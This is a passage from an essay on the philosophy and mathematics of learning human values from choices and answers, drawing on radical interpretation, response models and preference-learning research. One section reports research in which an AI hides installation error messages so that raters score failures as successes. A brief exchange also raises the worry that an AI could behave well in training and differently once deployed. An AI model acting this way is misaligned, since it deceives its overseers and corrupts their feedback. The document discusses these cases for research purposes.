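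Another reader disputed that the alien was wrong, because people sometimes use excitement to express things they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong agrees that the truth is more complicated than "trust calm speech". This makes the story a less clear example of error, but it also means developers who label one kind of speech as sincere are taking sides in a disagreement among humans.

Another suggestion is that the alien could, like an experimental psychologist, find a fact that people have a motive to lie about and check whether they report it more accurately in public or in private. This would work for a poker player's claim to hold a king, because she could turn over the card. But she would still have to assume that people who are honest in private about cards are also honest in private about their values. The test would also not detect people who are sincerely mistaken about what they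 want.

The most important objection for AI came from a reader who could not see why the situation would ever arise. The reader argued that nobody can derive values from facts alone, so developers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and those would presumably show it which kind of speech to trust. The reader thought the real danger was an AI that fitted a crude built-in template to people, such as someone who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and that the solution would be a better template.

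Armstrong accepts that labels could close the gap. In a note added to the story, he says it is unclear whether a few trivial assumptions would be enough or whether we need many detailed and subtle ones. He told another reader that developers would have to define the human theory of mind explicitly or point to where it is in the human mind, and that they would probably need fewer labels if they had access to the brain.

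The reader seems right about this alien. A label corrects a machine because developers build the machine to accept the label as true, whereas the alien has to interpret the same sentence like any other remark. But developers can only label the errors they have thought of, and we can't tell from the story how many others there are.

### Solving for meaning, belief and desire together

In the 1970s, philosophers worked on a more general version of this problem called *radical interpretation*, which means working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines a speaker called Karl, whose word "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Suppose we don't know this, and Karl shouts "Ionlay!" at a large dog. The word might mean "large animal". Or it might mean "lion", and Karl has either mistaken the dog for one or is trying to trick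 us into running. We cannot tell what the word means without knowing what he believes and wants, but we would normally learn what he believes and wants by understanding what he says.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions. A theory of what the speaker's words mean therefore has to specify some of the speaker's beliefs at the same time. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he thought an interpreter could solve this problem by holding either belief or meaning steady while studying the other.

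Davidson's method was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true. If Karl has shouted "Ionlay!" at 99 lions and one dog, a charitable interpreter concludes that the word means "lion" and that he made one mistake. The interpreter has to judge what is true by their own beliefs, since they have no other standard. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a speaker at all without charity.

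The saver and her interviewer have an easier task because they share a language, but the interviewer must still interpret her answers. When she says she wants "security", she may mean money in the bank or having her family nearby. The interviewer's guess will depend on what the interviewer already thinks she values.

### Starting from choices between unknown sentences

To apply charity, an interpreter must know which sentences the speaker holds true. Davidson hoped to infer this from the speaker's choices using decision theory, the mathematical theory of how beliefs and desires combine to produce choices. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, describe his procedure using a speaker called Karla. The interpreter offers her pairs of sentences in her own language and observes which of each pair she would rather have true, without knowing what either means.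 The interpreter uses the pattern of her choices to identify an expression that works like "not both X and Y". All the other basic logical words can be defined from this one. For example, "not X" can be defined as "not both X and X".

The interpreter then uses a decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey. A theorem by Ethan Bolker shows that if Karla's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent them by two sets of numbers, one for how likely she thinks each sentence is and one for how much she wants it to be true. A sentence that is bound to be true has a desirability score of 0, because learning it would tell her nothing new. The desirability scores of any sentence and its negation, weighted by their probabilities, therefore add up to 0. Suppose Karla scores a sentence at 3 and its negation at −1. Without knowing what the sentence is about, the interpreter can work out that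 she gives it a probability of one quarter, because ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0.

Unfortunately, the interpreter observes only how Karla ranks the sentences, and the scores have to be inferred. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that in Jeffrey's theory, her preferences determine only the product of probability and score. Two very different interpretations can have the same products:

| | Probability of the sentence | Its score | Probability of its negation | Its score |
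|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | ¼ | 3 | ¾ | −1 |
| Second interpretation | ¾ | 1 | ¼ | −3 |

In both interpretations, the products are ¾ and −¾. An interpreter can adjust the numbers for all Karla's other sentences in the same way without changing how she ranks them, as long as none of them scores −1.5 or less in the first interpretation. But in the first interpretation she doubts the sentence and would be delighted if it were true, while in the second she expects it to be true and would be dismayed if it weren't. If people hold true whatever they think more likely than not, she holds the sentence true only in the second. A charitable interpreter then has different beliefs to make true in each case, and may assign different meanings to her words.

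Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider several decision theories that remove this ambiguity, and find that none of them suits an interpreter who is starting from scratch. Leonard Savage's theory requires Karla to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same outcome whether or not a meteorite kills everyone. James Joyce's theory takes as given which of two things she thinks more likely, which is part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley's theory uses preferences between conditional sentences, such as between "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer", which no choice of meals would reveal. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set aside the more basic puzzle of how the interpreter can tell whether Karla picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she believes it.

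They think it would be foolhardy to count on a future theory succeeding, though they don't claim that none could. Their result is a more serious problem for value learning than it may appear. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof depends on not knowing how rational someone is, but Davidson's procedure assumes that Karla chooses rationally, and the interpreter still can't separate what she wants from what she expects.

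### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis gives his interpreter much more to work with, namely every physical fact about Karl, including his brain and his history. He is not proposing a practical method. He wants to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, and he suggests six constraints that a correct interpretation should satisfy:

- *Charity.* Karl believes and desires what he ought to, which in practice means what we do, or what we would in his place.
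- *Rationalization.* His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness.* He tries not to say "Ionlay!" unless there is a lion, and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity.* A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation.* What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.
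- *The triangle principle.* His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

We take these constraints from our common-sense theory of people, not from observing Karl, and Lewis thinks this theory partly defines what beliefs and desires are. The constraints therefore serve as normative assumptions. Lewis anticipates the objection that charity rests on nothing better than our own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

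That is a reasonable answer when one human interprets another, but it makes the result depend on who is interpreting. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would each interpret Karla differently. Armstrong's alien was also being charitable when she assumed that people showed their sincerity as her own species would. An AI that applied charity by its own standards would attribute its own values to us, so developers would have to tell it whose values to start from.

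The constraints exclude much of what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Charity counts against the claim that the saver cares only about pigeons, and rationalization counts against a negated pair in which she works against her own wishes. Truthfulness limits how much of what people say an AI can treat as merely strategic, because if people rarely tried to say "Ionlay!" only of lions, the word would not mean "lion". But people could be truthful about lions, which others can see, and much less truthful about what they want. The manifestation principle covers only beliefs. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires but did not see how to state it, and an AI would need one to learn values from answers.

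In the method Lewis favours, the interpreter first finds beliefs and desires that make sense of everything Karl does, treating his speech like any other behaviour, and only then works out what his words mean. On this view, we have to know a good deal about what someone wants before we can learn more from their answers.

Lewis doubted that two conflicting interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. By contrast, the thesis of indeterminacy is that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, which traces the thesis to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy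 but compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, which has no effect on the weather. The saver's case is different, because whether a helpful machine should lock her account depends on whether it interprets her as "weak-willed" or "merely respectable".

### Charity towards a biased speaker

For the saver, the constraints conflict. Rationalization favours the interpretation that she is only giving the respectable answer, because then everything she does gets her what she wants. Charity favours the interpretation that her will is weak, if the interpreter thinks people ought to want a secure old age. Lewis thinks a person's desires may be indeterminate when no interpretation fits every constraint and several compromises are reasonable. His example is "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". The saver's desires could be indeterminate too, but a machine would still have to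 lock her account or leave it open.

Charity works well for mistakes that come from bad information, since Lewis wants us to attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. It is harder to apply to biases. When the business students offered more for a keyboard because their social security numbers were high, an interpreter determined to find them rational would have concluded that they wanted it more. An interpreter with the same bias might have seen nothing to explain. Psychologists have documented many such biases, but Lewis says that the constraints must come from common sense, and that using specialised scientific findings would change the subject.

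Nine years later, Lewis (1983) improved his treatment of unusual people in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* by comparing Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In most calculators of that model, a certain internal state means that register 17 contains a particular number. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from having its usual effects, we still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that counts as wanting fame in most humans, even if nothing he does would suggest it.

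This is one way to make sense of weak will. If the saver has the brain state that leads most people to save, she wants to save, and something else is interfering. However, Lewis insists that such exceptions are uncommon, because the state gets its meaning from what it usually does. The approach can therefore identify a bias peculiar to one person, but a bias that nearly everyone shares would count as part of what people want. What the saver wants also depends on which group she is compared with. If she is an exception among humans but typical of her own community, the two comparisons may give her different desires, and Lewis accepts that her desires would be indeterminate to that extent.

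### Whether people can be wrong about their own values

An exchange between Sophie Bridgers and a reader named Charlie raised the question of whether people's answers about their values could be correct by definition. Bridgers and her co-authors had argued that people will need to keep giving input to AI systems because human values keep changing, and that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about those values.

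Charlie objected that people answer differently in different contexts, and that turning those answers into good decisions can take sophisticated interpretation. Sometimes people also reject their own answers. Suppose someone says an AI should do one thing but, when asked about that answer, says it was poor and that the AI's own method of deciding is better. If people are always accurate about their values, the two statements must both be true, but the second implies that the first was wrong.

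Bridgers replied that she and her co-authors were claiming that something is a human value only if humans hold it, so an AI's action cannot accord with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They had not meant that people always describe their values accurately, since time pressure, lack of expertise and badly designed questions can all distort their answers. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, and suggested saying instead that humans are by definition the *source* of information about human values. Charlie agreed. The new wording avoids the contradiction, because a source can be unreliable, but it leaves open how to interpret what people say.

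They still disagreed about what to do when answers conflict. Bridgers wanted to improve the answers by choosing and training participants carefully, giving them time to deliberate, and using AI to point out biases and inconsistencies. For example, people could discuss a series of questions, then criticise a constitution that an AI had drafted for itself from their answers. The AI could object when their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

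Charlie thought this could not be the main plan. People are inconsistent even in settings we would call neutral, and their considered conclusions depend on fairly arbitrary things, such as what they read first. Someone might also think snap judgements are an important part of being human and object to a procedure designed to remove them. Charlie argued that it would be better to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. "The best conditions" are therefore a normative assumption too, because people have to decide whether an hour of deliberation brings the saver closer to her values or leads her away from them.

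Charlie added that an AI good enough at prediction would not need a real committee, which would be easier to manipulate. It could predict what the committee would say and use that as feedback. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, or that the AI had learned the right notion of values, without asking people. She also warned that an AI might behave well during training and differently once it was in use. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* expresses a similar worry about letting an AI reason about how to interpret people. If its author did not trust the AI to begin with, more steps of such reasoning would make the author trust it less.

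Bridgers's question is hard to avoid even if Charlie is right about prediction, because developers would have to convene some real committees to check the AI's predictions. Those committees could show that the AI knew what people would say. But to use their verdict as evidence about values, developers would also need reason to believe that people reviewing a draft constitution are less easily swayed than people answering the original questions. The exchange contains no evidence about that.

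## What answers reveal once a model of answering is assumed

Inferring values from answers, whether they come from a committee or a single interview, requires a *response model*, an explicit assumption about how values, beliefs and circumstances produce an answer. Economists call a quantity *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Response models can make values identified, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions.

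### The standard model of a comparison

Suppose somebody has to choose between A and B, which could be two chatbot responses or two ways to spend a windfall. The standard model gives the probability that they choose A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U_A − U_B)))

U_A and U_B are how much the person values options A and B, and b is how reliably they choose the option they value more. If b is 0, they choose at random.

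If someone picks A 73 per cent of the time, b(U_A − U_B) is about 1. This fits b = 1 and a gap of 1, which describes a person who clearly prefers A but often slips. It also fits b = 10 and a gap of 0.1, which describes a careful person who hardly minds which they get. And it fits b = −1 and a gap of −1, which describes a person who prefers B but tends to pick what they like less. Assuming that b is positive excludes the third person, and setting it to 1 or 10 also decides between the first two. The 73 per cent doesn't favour any of these assumptions, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

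Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually make the first two assumptions. They adjust the reward model's scores until the formula, with b set to 1, makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), which did much to establish the method, also assumes that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. On that assumption, choosing one option 73 per cent of the time implies a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1.

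Setting the reliability parameter b to 1 is harmless if people are equally reliable about everything, because it only fixes the units. But suppose raters are good at judging jokes (b = 10) and worse at judging medical advice (b = 1). If they prefer the better response 73 per cent of the time in both cases, the better response is worth 0.1 more for jokes and 1 more for medical advice. A reward model that uses the same b for both would treat these differences as equal, when the one for medical advice is ten times as large.

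The formula also doesn't explain why the person chose B the other 27 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume people always choose what is best for them, partly for reasons an observer can't see. On this view, B was better on those occasions. Some machine-learning researchers use the same formula but treat the choices of B as errors. A helpful machine would go along with those choices on the first view and try to prevent them on the second.

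### Errors that do not average out

The standard model allows only random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows what can go wrong, using simulated people who walk past cafés and doughnut stores. One of them sets out for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut store. They value the café more, but they give too much weight to whatever is close, so they go into the store when they reach it.

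An observer who allows only for random error will conclude that this person likes doughnuts, and will become more confident with every walk. But the doughnut chain has another branch nearer to where the person started, and someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone there. An observer who allows for temptation can infer from this that the person was heading for the café.

The same thing can happen with the saver. If she withdraws her money nine times in ten, the standard model with b = 1 assigns withdrawing a value about 2.2 points higher than leaving it in, because log 9 is about 2.2. If she withdraws out of weak will, she values leaving the money in more, so even the sign of that difference is wrong.

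*Supervised Reward Inference* summarises several results on *misspecification*, which means using the wrong response model. Skalse and Abate showed that assuming the standard kind of noisy choice reliably leads to the right behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. This condition is fairly weak, but the saver fails it at the bank if she is weak-willed. Hong and colleagues (2023) proved that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, arbitrarily small errors in the response model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values.

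However, mistakes can be helpful if the model describes them correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human Irrationality* (2021) that an irrational person can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one. Under the comparison formula, for example, someone who never slips always picks A, whether it is slightly or vastly better, but someone who sometimes slips does so less often when the gap is large, so an observer who knows b can measure the gap from how often they slip.

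### Options that a person cannot rank

Raters usually have to say which of two responses is better, even if they think neither is. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their novel is any good. Response A is candid and response B is kind. A rater may care about both candour and kindness but have no view on how to weigh them against each other. If she has to choose, she may pick A one day and B the next.

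Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare makes them look less rational than they are. This could affect how much a machine defers to them. In the situations Benavoli and colleagues study, a machine that is learning a person's preferences can act on its own judgement or leave the decision to the person. They prove that the machine will always accept supervision from a fully rational person. It will accept supervision from a less rational person only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

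Under the standard model, an even split between A and B means they are equally good. We can test this by improving A slightly, say by correcting a clumsy sentence. Suppose the rater picks the corrected version over the original 73 per cent of the time. If A and B were equally good, she should also pick the corrected version over B 73 per cent of the time. But if A is more candid, B is kinder, and she can't compare candour with kindness, she will still be split evenly between the corrected version and B.

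No set of scores fits all three of her answers. If she made each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores would put the corrected version above B and B above the original, and would predict that she picks B over the original about 58 per cent of the time. The scores would therefore imply a preference for kindness that she doesn't have, and the model would treat the mismatch with her answers as noise.

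Letting raters say that they can't compare the responses would avoid the invented ranking. But raters might also say this because they are tired or don't know enough about the subject, so the answer would need its own response model.

### What people want and what they expect

People's choices also depend on what they think will happen. Suppose a man pays into a pension 73 per cent of the times he has the chance, and b is 1. Paying in costs him 1 point of enjoyment now, and he gets the pension only if he lives to 65. For the gap to be 1, his chance of living that long, as he sees it, multiplied by how much he values the pension, must be 2. At least three people fit:

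| Chance he thinks he has of reaching 65 | How much he values the pension | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 8 | 1 |

If a machine told him that his real chance was 90 per cent, the first man would save slightly less often, while the third would save nearly every time. To help him, the machine needs information about which of these men he is.

Economists have studied this problem for decades in the field of *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers preferences from series of decisions that affect what people can do later. Rawat and Rust review results from the 1990s and early 2000s showing that behaviour alone does not identify rewards and beliefs together. Suppose a person faces two situations with two possible actions in each. Their behaviour gives us two numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. From these we would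 have to work out nine unknowns, which are their four rewards, their four beliefs about where each action leads, and how much they discount the future.

One solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. We would then look up the man's chance of living to 65 and work out how much he values his pension. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it gives the wrong answer for anyone who misjudges their chances.

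Even if we know a person's beliefs and how much they discount the future, many sets of rewards produce the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact result for people who choose with the standard kind of noise. Pick any number h(s) for each situation s. Then replace the reward for each action a with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

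where β is the discount factor. The person gains h on arriving in a situation and pays it back on leaving, so no plan becomes more attractive than before. Suppose h is 5 when someone has savings and 0 when they have none. Under the new rewards, the act of saving becomes more enjoyable and having savings becomes more of a burden. Nobody could distinguish a person with these rewards from one with the original rewards by watching them at the same bank. But if deposits there began to disappear, the person who enjoyed the act of saving would have less reason to stop.

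Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments, which assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. This is plausible for light reading, but Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless. If the assumed reward is wrong, the estimates of the other rewards will be wrong too.

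In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski recommended the more direct remedy of asking people what they expect. If the man says he has a 50 per cent chance of living to 65, he must value the pension at 4. This replaces an assumption about his beliefs with evidence, but the evidence is another answer that needs interpreting. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that some people who say "50 per cent" mean they have no idea. We can at least compare people's answers about how long they will live with how long they do live, across large groups, but we have no similar check on what they say they value.

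Sometimes we can instead infer beliefs from a known goal. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that did this for professional tennis players. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions about the form beliefs could take, they used where players aimed their serves to infer how players thought each choice would affect their chance of winning. We can't do this for the saver, because her goal is what we are trying to find out.

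Knowing the goal may not be enough either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise, sees how well each treatment works, and knows that the AI predicts these results correctly. The AI must then treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one set of beliefs the AI could have, given everything the observer knows, the second treatment scores 0.8 on average and the first scores 0.2. Under another set that fits equally well, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.4, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

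### Raters who are wrong about what an AI did

People who rate an AI's work may be wrong about what it did. In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, an AI installs software while the rater sees only the log. If the AI hides the error messages, a failed installation can look successful, and the rater gives it a high score. A developer who treats that score as an accurate measure of the work will train the AI to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that ignoring what raters can't see can lead to an AI that makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on showing off good work, or does both.

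A better response model would use what the rater *believes* happened. Suppose that raters who see a clean log think there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation worked. Their ratings put a clean log at 0.8 and a log with an error message at −1, on a scale where doing nothing is 0. If they are sure that an error message means failure, then failure is worth −1, and we can solve for success:

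0.9 × (value of success) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Success is therefore worth 1. A developer who ignored the raters' beliefs would give 0.8 to every installation with a clean log, including the failures.

This works only because raters sometimes knew that an installation had failed. If they had seen only clean logs, we would have one equation with two unknowns. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that taking account of what raters can see sometimes identifies their values and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no number of ratings will remove.

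The developer also needs to know what the raters believe. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré show that instead of an exact model of the raters' beliefs, a more general model that includes the correct one can be enough. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems. Their analysis is theoretical, and a developer could still choose a general model that leaves out what the raters actually thought.

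### Learning errors and values together

A machine might learn people's errors from data instead of assuming a particular kind of error. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using simulated agents with various biases moving around a grid. In one method, they trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards to learn how the agents turned rewards into behaviour, then used it to infer rewards from behaviour on new tasks. Another method had no known rewards and started by assuming that the agents were close to optimal.

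Learning how the agents behaved could be better than making a wrong assumption about it, but the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss was larger than the gain.

*Supervised Reward Inference* gets better results by skipping the planner and training a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples in which both are known. On the grid tasks from 2019, it recovered nearly all the available reward for every type of biased agent. Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrations showed only reaching towards the target, never picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

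The method can even learn from behaviour that is consistently wrong. In some demonstrations of a simpler task, the arm reached for the mirror image of the target, and the network learned to reverse this. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone does not. But the method cannot distinguish between rewards that go with the same behaviour, and can at best average them.

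It also needs a lot of data for harder tasks. When the demonstrations of picking and placing were especially misleading, robots covered 78 per cent of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, but 2 per cent after training on 80 tasks with 100 situations each. If the labelled situations left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

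The method assumes that people behave in new tasks as they did in the tasks with known rewards. We can easily build simulated agents that do this. For people, the obvious tasks with known rewards are games and experiments that pay for right answers. To use these to interpret the saver, we would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with her pension as volunteers make for a few dollars in a laboratory. We would also have to assume that the volunteers wanted the money and weren't trying to please the experimenter or finish early.

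Another approach is to list a few kinds of error and estimate the size of each. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with AI models that played three games about shared resources. They gave the models 24 profiles specifying how much to care about their own winnings, other players, inequality and the environment. Their response model allowed for players discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating earlier actions, or sometimes ignoring their preferences.

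Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming the players planned perfectly. The inferred preferences broadly matched the profiles, and a model fitted to one game predicted the others with some success. By contrast, preferences inferred from 15 standard tests, most developed for people, did not consistently predict how the AI models played.

The profiles are useful because the researchers can check their estimates against them. No such profile exists for a person, and better predictions alone wouldn't show that the estimates were right. The researchers can separate values from errors because their list of possible errors doesn't include a tendency to choose whatever one values least.

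Changing people's circumstances can also help separate preferences from errors. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that no amount of passive observation can separate a user's preferences from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. But a series of trials in which the system sets the rewards to zero can separate them if the bias depends on the user's beliefs. The method can fail for biases that stay fixed whatever the user believes, so a developer would have to know which type of bias the user has before relying on it.

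### What people approve of and what they do

People often disapprove of what they do. In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Sammy Martin proposes using this to separate values from biases. An AI would learn from people's actions and from whether they approve of various actions, including ones it suggests. Martin assumes that a person has the same preferences and beliefs when acting and when approving, but different biases. For example, people seem to discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they want. If Martin's assumption holds, any difference between what people do and what they approve of must come from bias.

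We can try this with the saver. Suppose she withdraws her money nine times in ten, but when she is asked later, she approves of leaving it in nine times out of ten. With b = 1, her actions put leaving the money at −2.2 compared with withdrawing it, and her approval puts it at +2.2. If each figure is her true preference plus some bias, then the two biases differ by 4.4 points. But there are three unknowns, her preference and the two biases, and only two figures:

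| Assumption | Her preference for leaving the money | Bias in her actions | Bias in her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is unbiased | +2.2 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Actions are unbiased | −2.2 | 0 | +4.4 |
| The biases are equal and opposite | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |

The first row describes someone with a weak will, and the second someone who gives the respectable answer. Comparing what she approves of with what she does shows the gap between them, but we need another assumption to decide which is closer to her values. If her wants really change between the interview and the bank, none of the rows is right, because there is no single preference to find.

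Martin thinks that approval is usually less biased than actions, or at least differently biased. He accepts that an AI would still need people to label some examples of bias, but hopes it would need fewer labels than if it learned from actions alone. How many fewer is an empirical question, and Martin suggests first checking whether machines that learn from approval behave differently from machines that learn from actions. The proposal seems most useful for biases that we already know affect approval and actions to different degrees. It can't detect a bias that affects both equally, such as a false belief that the saver holds both at the bank and at home.

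### Asking for reasons

A comparison shows which option someone chose, but not why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that this makes preferences a poor way to represent values. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the choice looks the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family. Preference data also mixes values with impulses, fashions and addictions. Economists have suggested counting only the preferences people would have with full information, or leaving out choices people make while addicted. But somebody then has to decide what counts as full information or addiction, and the preferences can't settle that.

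Edelman and colleagues add that we need some idea of what people value before we can choose which comparisons to show them. To find out whether someone values integrity, we might ask about telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise that has become difficult. We would choose those questions because we already know what integrity is.

AI alignment researchers often use preferences without discussing any of this. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. However, they found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues. Those four are largely about learning from human preferences, so the sample probably overstates how much the field relies on preferences.

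Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried asking people for their reasons. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and consider important in themselves. If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about.

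The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions somebody might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one was about the weapons used by rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked participants what they thought an AI should consider in its response. If they gave a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making similar choices, or about someone they admired. It turned their replies into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to, which they could edit until satisfied. For the abortion question, one card might be about helping the girl make her own decision, and another about helping her find someone with more life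 experience to talk to. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, and each arrow applied in a particular context. The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people consider it wiser than other values that also score highly.

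The graph had only one small loop, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants said they felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value was placed fairly. Participants whose first replies sounded ideological were as satisfied as the rest. The researchers also looked at 60 conversations with people who had considered or had an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance, although the evidence is limited to one value on one question.

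This process produces much more detail than a series of comparisons. It could help with the career example, because an interviewer can ask whether someone is ambitious or giving in to their family. But treating a card as a record of someone's values assumes that the reasons they give are the ones that guide their choices, or the ones that should. A participant who approves a card written by GPT-4 may be accepting a plausible description that isn't theirs, much like the people in the park who defended reversed answers in Hall and colleagues' study. And if the saver says whatever sounds respectable, her card will list respectable values that may not be hers.

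The arrows depend on further assumptions. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Telling some participants the same story in reverse would show how much of the agreement came from the values rather than the story. Participants endorsed values from other questions about as often as values from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that people approve of most cards that sound wise.

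Using PageRank also assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next. If one group thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, then D gets some credit for being wiser than B, even if nobody compared the two. The researchers found some support for this over a single step and say that longer chains need more study. They also left out about 4 per cent of conflicts because people could not agree on which value was wiser, and they had not yet tried the method outside the United States.

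## How people work out what others want

The saver's sister can say at once why the saver keeps emptying her account, though she has never written down a response model. People make judgements like this all the time, and others, including the person concerned, often agree with them. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to the sister as much as to a machine, because the saver's behaviour fits more than one interpretation.

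Armstrong found his result counterintuitive at first, and he thinks there is a strong argument against it. People can estimate what others want by watching them. Those being watched often confirm the estimates, which also help predict what they will do next. So people seem to infer preferences from behaviour, which should be impossible if his result is correct.

### Shared machinery

Armstrong's reply, in *Humans interpreting humans*, is that natural selection is lazy. People use much the same mental machinery to interpret each other, and they also use it on themselves. Call this machinery E, and let h be a record of what a person K does in ordinary circumstances. Two observers, H and J, will then reach similar conclusions about K. K also knows about private thoughts and feelings, which we can add to the record to get h⁺, but K interprets them with similar machinery:

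E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(h⁺)

The three agree because they make the same assumptions, and the record alone would not have led them there.

Shared mental modules also explain why people predict each other's behaviour well. Armstrong suggests that people have a second module, P, which uses E's conclusions to predict behaviour. E and P work well together because they evolved together. But if another species had an E that always produced the negated pair, its members would think that humans hate everything they pursue and are very bad at avoiding it. If their P had evolved to match, they would predict us just as well as we predict each other. Good predictions therefore don't show that E is right about what people want.

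Armstrong gives three examples of conclusions that most people would accept without a brain scan. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The second conclusion concerns the planner, while the other two concern feelings and attitudes.

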